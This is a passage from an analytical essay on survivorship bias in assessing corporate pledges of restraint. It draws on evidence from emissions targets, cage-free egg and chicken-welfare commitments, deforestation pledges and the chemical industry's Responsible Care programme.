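| 1 | 50% | 64% | 90% |
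| 2 | 33% | 47% | 82% |
| 5 | 17% | 26% | 64% |
| 16 | 6% | 10% | 36% |
| 50 | 2% | 3% | 15% |

Sceptics as well as enthusiasts need evidence for the visibility ratio they assume. Suppose restraint spreads in half of the remembered cases, and a sceptic replies that the true figure is one in fifty. That reply implies a visibility ratio of 49, meaning that a success is 49 times as likely to be remembered as a failure. This may be right, since a restraint that changes an industry gets into textbooks, while one that nobody copies may not get into a newspaper. But researchers can measure the ratio only where they have a full list of pledges to compare with the remembered ones.

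The ratio probably differs among the three tests of success. Often only someone who checks can tell whether a company kept its word, but a restraint that spreads leaves evidence at every company that adopts it. Academic research adds to this imbalance. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, observe that studies of organisations typically focus on widely diffused practices because more data about them are available. The record may therefore exaggerate the rate of spread more than the other two rates.

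The method doesn't work on a collection with no failures, because the recorded odds of success are infinite and stay infinite whether divided by 16 or by 50. Such a collection isn't strong evidence that failures are rare, either. With a true success rate of 10 percent and a visibility ratio of 16, successes would make up 64 percent of the record, and three cases taken from it at random would all be successes about a quarter of the time (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.26). If the person choosing the cases wanted successes, all three would almost certainly be successes.

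### How failures go missing

The formula treats all missing failures alike, but failures go missing in several ways, some of which distort the estimated success rate more than a low value of f does.

Many failures never enter the record because nobody reports them. Others disappear from it later, when a company redesigns its website or deletes an awkward page. A deleted page may survive in an archive, so the visibility ratio is higher for a newspaper reader than for a researcher who searches old copies of company websites. Companies sometimes remove pages for reasons other than embarrassment. The soy traders' pact was still in force when Brazil's competition investigators ordered its documents removed from the members' websites.

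A company can also replace an old target with a new one, which hides a failure and adds a pledge that has not had time to fail. Someone who saw only Mars's 2025 promise of dye-free sweets would record a new pledge that was on schedule, when it was what remained of a broader promise that Mars had missed four years earlier.

Redefining a failure as a success distorts the success rate more than omitting it, because the case stays in the record and is counted as a success. Suppose that, in the first example, companies persuade the public to count another 5 percent of the failures as successes. The record now holds 12.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a success rate of 74 percent. Dividing the recorded odds of success by the visibility ratio of 16 now gives a success rate of 15 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

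Pledges that are not yet due cause a different error. Suppose 50 of 100 pledges have come due, and companies kept 5 of them and broke 45. A compiler who counts every pledge without a known breach as a success will report a success rate of 55 percent. The rate among pledges that have come due is 10 percent.

Geddes discusses a similar problem in studies that follow one country over time. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that Chile's inflation would come under control as rival groups learned that competing for ever larger shares was futile. Inflation was 33 percent in 1959, then 5 percent, then 10 percent in 1961, when his figures ended. It rose again over the next decade. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) defend Hirschman, noting that Geddes's quotation omits a sentence in which he allowed for the opposite outcome. They add that stopping at an unlucky date is a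 random error, not a bias. This is fair for inflation, since a series can end on a high as easily as on a low. For pledges, however, stopping early tends to overstate success, because companies rarely return to a pledge they have broken.

### Learning the wrong lessons from successes

Missing failures distort conclusions about why restraint works as well as how often it works. In an example from Geddes, scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled labour, and several concluded that controlling workers helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth in a group of East Asian countries but 7 percent in the developing world as a whole, where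 the more repressive countries grew, if anything, slightly more slowly.

The East Asia specialists studied the region they knew and had not necessarily chosen its countries for their growth. But those economies had grown by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region had much the same effect as choosing countries that grew fast. Someone who takes all their examples of restraint from car safety, where governments later made the safer practice compulsory, may unintentionally make the same mistake.

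Collier and Mahoney doubt that selection explains Geddes' result, because looking only at cases with high outcomes usually makes a real cause appear weaker, not stronger. In their illustration, the line relating a cause to its effect has a slope of 0.77 across all cases but 0.18 among those with the highest outcomes. The slope falls because cases with little of the cause reach the top group only if something else has helped them. They suspect that the contrast Geddes found comes more from which countries she compared and how she classified a few of them. If they are right, her example is weaker than it looks, but success-only samples are still unreliable. They can make a useless factor look essential, because nobody checks the failures for it, or make a useful factor look unimportant.

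Geddes also tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, in which military threats from abroad play an important part. Geddes found eight occasions on which a Latin American country with the social structure the theory requires lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Collier and Mahoney object that Skocpol had limited her theory to states without a colonial past, which excludes all of Latin America. Sekhon argues in *Quality Meets Quantity* that Geddes' figures count against the theory only if a threat must always produce a revolution. If a threat merely makes revolution more likely, the figures support the theory, because revolutions were even rarer in the many periods without a defeat. Similarly, if corporate pledges made under a certain condition fail seven times in eight, the condition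 may still be worth having if pledges made without it fail even more often. Sekhon agrees with Geddes, though, that Skocpol's choice of cases was a weakness, because her book did not supply the figures for this comparison.

#### Why survivors make risk look wise

Managers who learn from other companies also see mostly survivors. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) argues that among survivors, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average.

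In an invented example, a hundred cautious companies each break even. Another hundred gamble, and half of them make a profit of $20 million each while the other half lose $20 million each and close. The average result is zero in both groups. But an observer who arrives later finds only the hundred cautious companies, which made nothing, and the fifty surviving gamblers, which each made $20 million, and concludes that gambling is more profitable.

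Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Denrell thought that a person also needs these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". Similarly, a company that gives up a great deal, in public and alone, may change its industry or end up like Smith & Wesson, but a collection of successes includes only the first outcome. Companies usually outlive their failed pledges, however, so the failures are easier to find than if the companies had closed.

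Even when failures are on record, the way people describe them can hide how similar they were to the successes. Denrell notes that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the decisions were much the same. An analyst who codes old pledges for "strong leadership" after learning how they ended will tend to find it in the pledges that succeeded.

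#### A trait that every success shares

Denrell jokes to his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. The flaw in this reasoning is easy to spot because everyone knows that unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too. The same flaw is harder to spot with corporate pledges because few people know what the failures had in common.

Suppose that 10 of 100 pledges succeeded, and that chief executives publicly backed all 10. If they also backed all 90 failures, their support does not help predict which pledges will succeed. If they backed only 45 of the failures, then 10 of the 55 pledges with support succeeded (18 percent) and none of the 45 without it did. The ten success stories are the same in both cases, so they cannot show on their own whether support predicts success.

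Choosing cases to suit a theory increases the bias. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary population in which 17 people succeed, 6 of whom have a certain trait. A writer who picks five of the successes, four of them with the trait, makes the trait look like a cause of success. Yet most of the 17 lack it, and across the whole population it is associated with failure.

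### What a collection of successes can prove

Studies of successes alone have at least three uses. Collier and Mahoney think that methodologists who consider such studies worthless for explanation go too far.

One well-documented success story in which rivals freely copied a costly restraint would prove that this can happen. Success stories can also show how it happened, step by step, and suggest causes that nobody had thought of. Geddes herself calls such studies "ideal for digging into the details". Collier and Mahoney argue that when little is known about a subject, close work on one or two cases may be more productive than a broad comparison by someone who does not understand any of the cases well enough to classify it.

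The third use is to test for necessary conditions, meaning conditions without which success cannot occur. Suppose someone claims that restraint spreads only when a regulator is threatening to act. A single success without such a threat would refute the claim. Failed pledges are irrelevant because they cannot contradict it, whether or not a regulator was threatening to act. A researcher testing the claim should therefore look for successes, especially any that may have occurred without a threat.

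Passing the test does not show that a condition matters much, since toothbrushing would pass too. A company also cannot judge its chances from a necessary condition, because every success may have needed a threatening regulator while most pledges made under such a threat still failed. The successes must be selected fairly, because a condition is certain to pass if a writer picked the successes for having it. Sekhon points out that this kind of reasoning by elimination, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, assumes a single cause that always produces its effect and no measurement errors. A researcher who overlooks even one private warning from a regulator will wrongly reject a regulatory threat as a necessary condition.

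Lifchits and colleagues explain that one can also legitimately infer that a trait is associated with success if it is more common among successes than among all cases. To apply this to pledges, a researcher needs a representative set of successful pledges and the trait's frequency among all pledges. The researcher could estimate that frequency from a random sample of announcements, without finding out how each pledge turned out. This would test many popular theories about what makes restraint work with little effort, although it would not give the success rate.

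The defence does not extend to the success rate, because success can be possible, work through a particular mechanism and depend on necessary conditions whether it is common or rare. Collier and Mahoney suggest that researchers can partly compensate for missing failures by considering what would have happened otherwise, for instance if Volvo had charged for its patent. That may help explain one outcome, but it cannot show how many other companies tried something similar.

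### Whether a warning is enough

The missing failures may not matter if people know that success stories are hand-picked and discount them. Lifchits and colleagues tested this with 1,650 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked participants to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion.

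One group first saw the names of five successful founders who had graduated, and another saw five who had dropped out. Both lists covered the same companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each of which had at least one graduate and one dropout among its founders. A third group saw no examples. The researchers told the first two groups that there were also plenty of examples of the opposite kind, and asked them to confirm that the founders on their list had been chosen because they had graduated or dropped out. Participants also learned that the founders they were betting on would come from a separate, representative database. The analysis excluded anyone who failed these checks, under rules fixed in advance, leaving 1,317 people.

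| Examples shown | Number of people | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The two sets of examples moved the bets 55 percentage points apart (95 percent confidence interval, 49 to 60). The effect was 1.19 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Compared with seeing no examples, seeing the graduates moved the bets by 40 points (h = 0.88), and seeing the dropouts moved them by 15 (h = 0.31). The right response was to ignore both lists, because they carried no information about a founder drawn at random.

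Although nobody had suggested why education might matter, 49 percent of participants who saw examples of graduates and 32 percent of those who saw dropouts gave a causal explanation for their bet. Some wrote that a business degree gives a founder more insight, others that a dropout could be a visionary. Among those who gave explanations, 85 percent of the people who had seen graduates argued for the graduate, compared with 38 percent of those who had seen dropouts. Explanations were most common, at 66 percent, in the group that had seen no examples, so the examples did not create the urge to explain.

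At most about 3 percent of participants in any group said they had given the answer the experimenters seemed to want. The results were similar when the researchers included the people who had failed the checks. But the researchers acknowledge that a choice between two options can make a small change of mind look large. Participants also had little reason to think hard, since they had a 1 in 500 chance of winning $1, which made a bet worth a fifth of a cent on average. A board deciding whether to give up a product has far more at stake and usually already knows something about its industry.

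The experiment did not test stories about corporate restraint, and the effect on experts may well be smaller. But its examples were only names in a table, without the engineer, the rescued passengers and the grateful industry that make the Volvo story memorable. Its warning was also plainer than most readers of such stories get. If a writer tells three success stories and adds that they may not be typical, the caveat is unlikely to cancel their effect.

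## Cohort studies that followed pledges to their deadlines

Researchers can avoid studying only the remembered cases with a cohort study. They list every pledge of a certain kind, regardless of how it ended, and then find out what happened to each one. Companies have made enough dated pledges about greenhouse gases, farm animals and forests for researchers to try this on all three. The results show how often companies keep their pledges but not how often rivals copy them, so they cover only one of the three kinds of success.

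### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. These companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes that year, about 5 percent of the world total. They took the targets from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which surveys companies every year about their effect on the climate. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought. The average target called for a 24 percent cut.

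Because the survey is annual, the researchers could see when a company stopped mentioning a target. They counted a target as achieved if the company reported reaching it by 2020, and as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short. If the company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without reaching it, they counted it as disappeared. They also searched two news databases for articles about the outcomes.

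| Outcome | Companies | Share of all companies | Companies in the news for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |
| Total | 1,041 | 100% | 51 |

News coverage showed 48 successes among 51 companies, a success rate of 94 percent. Among the 721 companies that reported a final result, the rate was 88 percent, and across the full list it was 61 percent. Reported failures explain little of the difference, because for every company that reported a failure, between three and four let a target disappear.

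#### A measured visibility ratio

The visibility ratio, which was assumed in the earlier examples, can be calculated from these figures. The news covered 7.6 percent of the companies that achieved their targets (48 of 633) and 0.7 percent of those that failed or let their targets disappear (3 of 408). A success was therefore about 10 times as likely to be in the news.

Most of this imbalance comes from the disappeared targets. Of the 88 companies that reported a failure, 3.4 percent were in the news, so an achieved target was only about twice as likely to get coverage as a reported failure. Journalists seem to have been fairly willing to write about failures they knew of, but a company that stops mentioning a target gives them no event to report.

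The ratio of 10 is uncertain, partly because it depends on just three failures. If the researchers had found six, the ratio would have been about 5. Their method may also have favoured successes. They searched headlines for 15 words and phrases that suggest success, such as "achieve" and "surpass", but only five that suggest failure, such as "miss", and none that suggest a company had abandoned its target. They also stopped at the end of 2021, less than three months after CDP had given investors the 2020 data.

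*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier version of the study by Lu, Kim and Jiang, gives a much lower ratio. It reports only 14 news articles about achieved targets, along with the same three failures. Even if each article was about a different company, the ratio would be about 3. A range of 3 to 10 reasonably summarizes the two searches, but the figure for another kind of pledge would probably differ.

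#### What happened to the disappeared targets

Some companies probably removed a target because they expected to miss it, but Jiang and colleagues think that others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one that had a later deadline. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline instead had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Finnair may have been raising its ambitions, postponing the test, or both.

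Companies that stopped reporting on their targets had, on average, been cutting emissions about as fast as those that achieved theirs, though more of them had fallen behind schedule in earlier years. Only 15 percent of them stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic was not the main reason.

Many companies continued to disclose their total emissions after they stopped mentioning the target. The researchers could therefore check the outcomes for those with absolute targets, which limit total emissions instead of emissions per unit of output, and found that 63 percent would have missed. If that share holds for all 320 companies, about 202 missed their targets and 118 met them without saying so. Adding the 118 to the 633 known successes raises the success rate to 72 percent. The visibility ratio in the published study then falls from 10 to about 6.

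The 72 percent figure may overstate the pledges' success. Lockdowns reduced many companies' total emissions in 2020, which made absolute targets easier to meet without any effort. It is also debatable whether a company deserves credit for meeting a target it had stopped mentioning. Emissions fall either way, but these cases probably shouldn't count as successes when judging whether a public promise binds the company that made it.

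Even the 61 percent figure relies on companies' own reports. Jiang and colleagues checked the reports against emissions data and found that companies with failed targets had indeed cut emissions less. But they left out companies that had stopped answering the CDP survey, reasoning that they had probably left because of outside business events. Some may have left because their results were embarrassing. The study also counted a company as a success if it achieved one target and let another disappear, but as a failure if it achieved one and openly failed another.

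The rate may also be lower for targets that end in 2030. The companies with 2020 targets were larger than others in the CDP survey and had better environmental records, while companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse records. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

#### Why companies stay silent

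Companies gained from announcing a target and lost little by failing to meet it. After a company announced a target, media sentiment towards it and its environmental scores from two rating agencies improved significantly. When companies missed their targets, the researchers found no significant fall in share prices, media sentiment or environmental scores compared with companies that had achieved theirs, and no increase in critical shareholder proposals. The one exception was a lower score from one of the agencies for companies that missed an easy target.

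The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies with failed targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases, all announcing successful results, and all twelve then received news coverage.

The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. From the day before the news article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8 percent and FedEx's fell 4.2 percent, after adjusting for the market's movements. Both companies received shareholder proposals on the environment the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the share price falls or the proposals. But if companies risk more by admitting a failure than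 by saying nothing, more of them will say nothing, and the public record will become more biased.

### Cage-free eggs and better conditions for chickens

Campaign groups have persuaded more than 2,750 companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, lists the pledges and publishes the share of those due that companies have fulfilled. If a company stops mentioning its pledge, the pledge stays on the list as unfulfilled.

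The Open Wing Alliance (2023) reported that companies had fulfilled 89 percent of the pledges due by 2022. By July 2025 they had fulfilled 92 percent of those due by 2024, a record that Sarfas thought "bodes well" for the hens.

The largest group of pledges, more than 1,000 or about 40 percent of the total, was due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 percent of all the pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 93 percent of those due by 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, which uses data from the tracking site Chicken Watch.

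The 64 percent includes the older pledges, so the rate for the 2025 deadline alone must be much lower. If the 1,000 pledges due in 2025 are 40 percent of the total, there are 2,500 altogether. If the other 1,500 were all due by 2024, companies fulfilled 1,600 of the 2,500 pledges (64 percent), including 1,395 of the older ones (93 percent). They therefore fulfilled the remaining 205 from the 1,000 due in 2025, or about 20 percent. But some pledges have deadlines after 2025. If only 1,000 were due by 2024, the same calculation gives 35 percent. The true rate is probably between 20 and 35 percent.

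#### Why the rate fell

Timing explains part of the fall. Companies with older deadlines had extra months or years to finish late, whereas the February count came within two months of the 2025 deadline. A commenter on Betts (2025), which announced the 92 percent figure, suggested making the years comparable by counting only the pledges that companies had fulfilled by the end of the year in which they were due. The 2025 rate will probably rise as companies finish late and publish their results, but it is still far below 92 percent.

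The companies with early deadlines probably also had an easier task. Many fulfilled pledges were in Europe, where the law has banned the barest cages since 2012. Many companies chose 2025 because campaigners pressed them or because it had become the customary date, not because they had worked out how long the change would take. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that finished took 6.6 years on average.

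Companies that missed the deadline often blame high prices and a shortage of cage-free eggs. One researcher estimated that 75 percent of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges, but the share is about 46 percent, up from 6 percent in 2015. The companies are partly responsible for the shortage because, according to Faunalytics, farmers typically don't convert their barns until buyers require it. In a survey of 37 American egg producers, 49 percent expected ample supply in 2025 and 2026, and 46 percent expected only brief shortages.

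Many large companies promised to change worldwide but did so mainly in the West. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its egg pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates on LiveNews.co.nz. The American figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes hotels in places where the law already regulates eggs, and hotels that serve no eggs.

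The 92 percent figure is a good example of censoring. It was accurate for the pledges that had come due but a poor guide to the rest, because companies facing the hardest changes had tended to choose later deadlines.

#### The withdrawals of 2026

After the deadline, several companies changed what they had promised. Unilever said it would end its commitment to use 100 percent cage-free eggs worldwide. It reports using only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but in Asia and Oceania the share was 7 percent in 2023. In September 2026 Kraft Heinz limited its pledge to North America and Europe. The catering company Sodexo extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin' and Arby's, no longer states the global goal on its website.

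As these cases show, a pledge's outcome can be hard to classify. Unilever dropped its worldwide goal but kept the pledge in two large markets, so a researcher could reasonably call the pledge weakened rather than dropped. Kraft Heinz and Sodexo clearly weakened theirs, and Inspire's global goal disappeared. A list that allows only "fulfilled" and "not fulfilled" would put all four in the same category as a company that had done nothing.

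Some failures were plainer. The American supermarket chain Kroger did not meet its 2025 pledge, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reports that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had fallen short on pledges about ten years old, while some other companies had reached 100 percent.

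#### Who does the counting

The groups that count the cage-free pledges also campaigned for them. They have reason to report high success rates, which show donors that the campaigns work, and to publicise failures, which puts pressure on the companies that are behind. The Humane League, one of the groups in the alliance, celebrated the 92 percent in 2025. A year later, on a page called *These Household Brands Broke Their Word* (2026), it asked the public to write to food manufacturers. Both messages can be accurate, and the campaigners check companies' claims using public documents, suppliers or outside audits. It would still be better if someone without a stake in the result repeated the count.

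The alliance also counts companies rather than hens, so a café chain that buys a few thousand eggs has the same weight as a supermarket that buys millions. As the commenter on Betts's post pointed out, the rate will overstate progress if the companies that fall behind are the biggest buyers.

#### The Better Chicken Commitment

Companies have done far worse on a broader promise about chickens raised for meat. The 2016 Better Chicken Commitment asks them to buy only from farms that give the birds more space and better housing, use slower-growing breeds and slaughter the birds humanely, with an outside body checking compliance. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6 percent of the commitments due by 2025, and 76 percent of the companies had not publicly reported any progress. Only about one in four of those that had reported progress had fully complied.

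The 6 percent figure leaves out some partial progress, because a company has to meet all five requirements to count. Many British companies have given chickens more space but refused to change breeds, because slower-growing birds cost more to raise. In the Netherlands the whole chicken industry has met a stricter standard, apparently because farmers, processors and retailers cooperated. That is encouraging for chicken welfare, but it is little evidence of what one company can do alone. More than 350 further commitments were due in 2026.

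### Deforestation pledges

Global Canopy, a British non-profit organisation, has assessed companies' promises on deforestation every year since 2014. Its Forest 500 covers the 500 companies with the most influence over trade in nine products linked to forest loss, including beef, soy and palm oil. Companies are included whether or not they have made a pledge, so the assessment also counts those that never did. In Global Canopy's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026), 168 of the 500 had no deforestation pledge for any of their products, and 24 of these had not made one since the assessments began. Campaigners criticise Land O'Lakes, one of the 24, for breaking its promise about eggs, but they can't accuse it of breaking a promise about forests because it hasn't made one.

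According to the news site Rinnovabili, nearly half of the 500 companies had at least one pledge to end deforestation by 2025, the same deadline the egg buyers had chosen. Global Canopy concludes that the high-profile targets for that year "have now been missed", but it does not say how many companies kept or broke theirs, so no one can calculate a success rate like those for emissions and eggs.

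The nearest substitute is the share of companies reporting that more than half of the volume they produce or buy is free of deforestation and the destruction of other natural habitats.

| Product | Companies with a deforestation pledge | Companies reporting that over half their volume is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 76% | 40% |
| Timber | 75% | 14% |
| Cocoa | 56% | 9% |
| Pulp and paper | 54% | 13% |
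| Soy | 48% | 7% |
| Coffee | 47% | 5% |
| Rubber | 41% | 0% |
| Beef | 39% | 7% |
| Leather | 29% | 1% |

Altogether, 120 companies pass this test for at least one product, so at most 36 percent of the 332 companies with a pledge do. The test is lenient, because a company that promises to end deforestation in its supply chain should aim for all of its volume. Only 19 companies, or 6 percent of those with a pledge, have strong pledges for all their products and report much better progress than the rest.

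These figures could be too low, because Global Canopy looks only at what companies publish on their websites. A company that buys clean rubber but doesn't mention it would score the same as one that has never checked. The low scores therefore combine broken promises with poor reporting, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

#### Backing out and moving the date

During the 2025 assessment, 14 companies, or 4 percent of those with a pledge, abandoned a pledge, softened its wording or left a certification scheme. Global Canopy presents this as a small number, but if 4 percent backed out every year, about a third would have done so within ten years.

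The companies do not always agree that they have backed out. Global Canopy counted Minerva, a Brazilian meatpacker, among those that had because the company changed its wording to cover only illegal deforestation. Minerva told Mongabay (*EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress*, 2026) that it had only ever promised to end illegal deforestation. Nike removed paper and packaging from its sustainability reporting without explanation a year after making a pledge about them.

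A company can improve its score by making a new promise with a later deadline. In 2020 the clothing company H&M published a policy to use only deforestation-free leather by 2025. In 2024 it signed a broader pledge with a 2030 deadline, which also covers grasslands and wetlands. Global Canopy's *Companies profit, forests fall* (2025) describes this as a stronger approach, and H&M's score for its commitments rose from 66 to 93 percent. The new pledge is stronger, but it draws attention away from the 2025 deadline.

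The list of companies also changes. Global Canopy makes small adjustments every year, mostly because of mergers, and expanded the list from 350 to 500 companies in 2024. The share of companies with pledges for all their products fell from 33 to 27 percent that year, largely because the assessment had added coffee, cocoa and rubber. To find out what became of the pledges made in 2014, a researcher would have to follow the original companies one by one.

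### Cost, clarity and outside monitoring

The table compares the four kinds of pledge.

| Pledge | What it costs | What counts as keeping it | Who checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets for 2020 | An average cut of 24% | Reaching one number | Mostly the companies themselves | 61%, or about 72% with silent successes |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | Eggs cost at least 8–19% more to produce | One change to housing | Campaign groups | 64%; perhaps 20–35% of those due in 2025 |
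| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | Chicken costs 6–22% more to produce | Five requirements at once | Campaign groups | 6% |
| Deforestation pledges | Tracing products back to the land they came from | Varies by product and company | Global Canopy, from company websites | Unknown, but apparently low |

Cost seems to have affected which companies succeeded in the climate study. Energy and materials companies, which find it hard to cut emissions, met their targets least often, while health care, finance and property companies were among the most successful. Cost explains less of the gap between eggs and chicken, since the estimated cost increases overlap. Whether shoppers will cover the extra cost may explain it better. A review of the economics of cage-free eggs found that producers could recover the cost through higher prices, but retailers doubt that shoppers will pay more for slower-growing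 chickens, despite what shoppers say in surveys. The chicken campaign is also much younger.

Clear pledges appear to do better, but partly because of how people count success. A company that meets four of the five chicken requirements gets no credit, while an egg buyer has only one change to make. A vague pledge can make a company look more successful than it is, because the company can define success itself. In 2024 Hershey reported that all its cocoa came from sources certified as deforestation-free, but Global Canopy does not consider all the certification schemes credible.

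The pledges with the least outside checking have the best record in the table. This may not mean that monitoring is ineffective, because companies that assess their own performance may overrate it. In the climate study, companies that received more news coverage on greenhouse gases achieved their targets more often, and fewer of their targets disappeared. But in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, companies achieved their targets less often, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under greater pressure may prefer removing a target to missing it, or that companies in other countries exaggerate their achievements. If the first explanation is right, scrutiny can lead a company either to keep its promise or to stop mentioning it.

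These pledges all commit companies to making or buying the same goods in a different way. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs can keep serving its customers, whereas CVS gave up selling tobacco. A promise to withdraw a product may be harder to keep than these rates suggest. Cohorts also leave out promises without a deadline, because there is no date by which to judge whether the company kept them.

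## Comparison studies of whether pledges changed conduct or law

A company can keep a pledge without changing anything if it promised what it was going to do anyway. A factory's emissions fall when it replaces old equipment or when fuel becomes expensive, and managers who expect the fall can safely promise it. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether voluntary programmes lower emissions or merely let companies take credit for reductions they already expected.

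To judge whether pledges changed conduct, researchers need to know what similar companies without a pledge did over the same years. Fulfilment rates leave out this comparison. Suppose the companies that set a climate target cut their emissions by 24 percent, and otherwise similar companies with no target cut theirs by 20 percent. Even if every company with a target met it, the targets seem to explain only 4 percentage points of the cut.

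Whether the EPA's 33/50 programme appears to have worked depends on which reductions are counted. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies reached the second target a year early. But the 1988 baseline gave them credit for reductions they had made before the programme existed, and two of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, so the law was already forcing companies to phase them out. In 2006 the economist Shanti Gamper-Rabindran showed that leaving out those two chemicals overturned earlier findings that the programme had worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a continuing dispute among economists, some of whom find such programmes quite effective and others useless or even harmful.

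Most of the programmes researchers have tested this way are joint pledges rather than unilateral restraint. Studies of them can still show whether a promise changes the behaviour of the company that makes it, but it is hard to say whether companies are more or less likely to keep a joint pledge than a unilateral one. A joint pledge should be easier to keep because rivals bear the same cost, but a company that breaks one can go unnoticed among the other members.

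### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Member companies had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies had to keep reducing waste but could decide by how much, and they graded their own progress.

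King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using legally required reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. This let them distinguish a badly run plant from one that was merely large or in a dirtier line of business.

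When the programme began, members polluted more than other firms of their size and sector, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation in firms' relative emissions per year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

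A before-and-after study would have made Responsible Care look much better, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The association could have presented its members' share of that drop as an achievement of the program.

King and Lenox mention a possible flaw in their data. If members reported emissions more carefully than other firms, members would have looked dirtier than they were. If their 1990 emissions were overstated, their slower progress afterwards might partly reflect how little they had left to cut.

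#### Firms that choose to join

Companies choose whether to join, which can bias the comparison in either direction. A well-run company may join because the codes require no change from it, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. King and Lenox suspected instead that dirty companies were more likely to join because they had more to gain from the respectability of membership.

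Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted whether each plant's owner would join Responsible Care from factors that should not directly affect that plant's pollution, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed. Comparing plants by predicted membership, they estimated that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The estimate assumes that long-standing members did not differ from other firms in other ways that affect pollution, which nobody can fully check.

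The same two economists reached a very different conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A simpler method, pairing members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large.

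One plausible explanation is that accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion stops production and gets into the news, while slightly higher routine emissions do neither. If so, a company would follow the parts of a code that serve its interests and neglect the rest.

These results describe Responsible Care in its early form, before it made certification by an outside body compulsory in 2005 (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

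#### Rivals that copy

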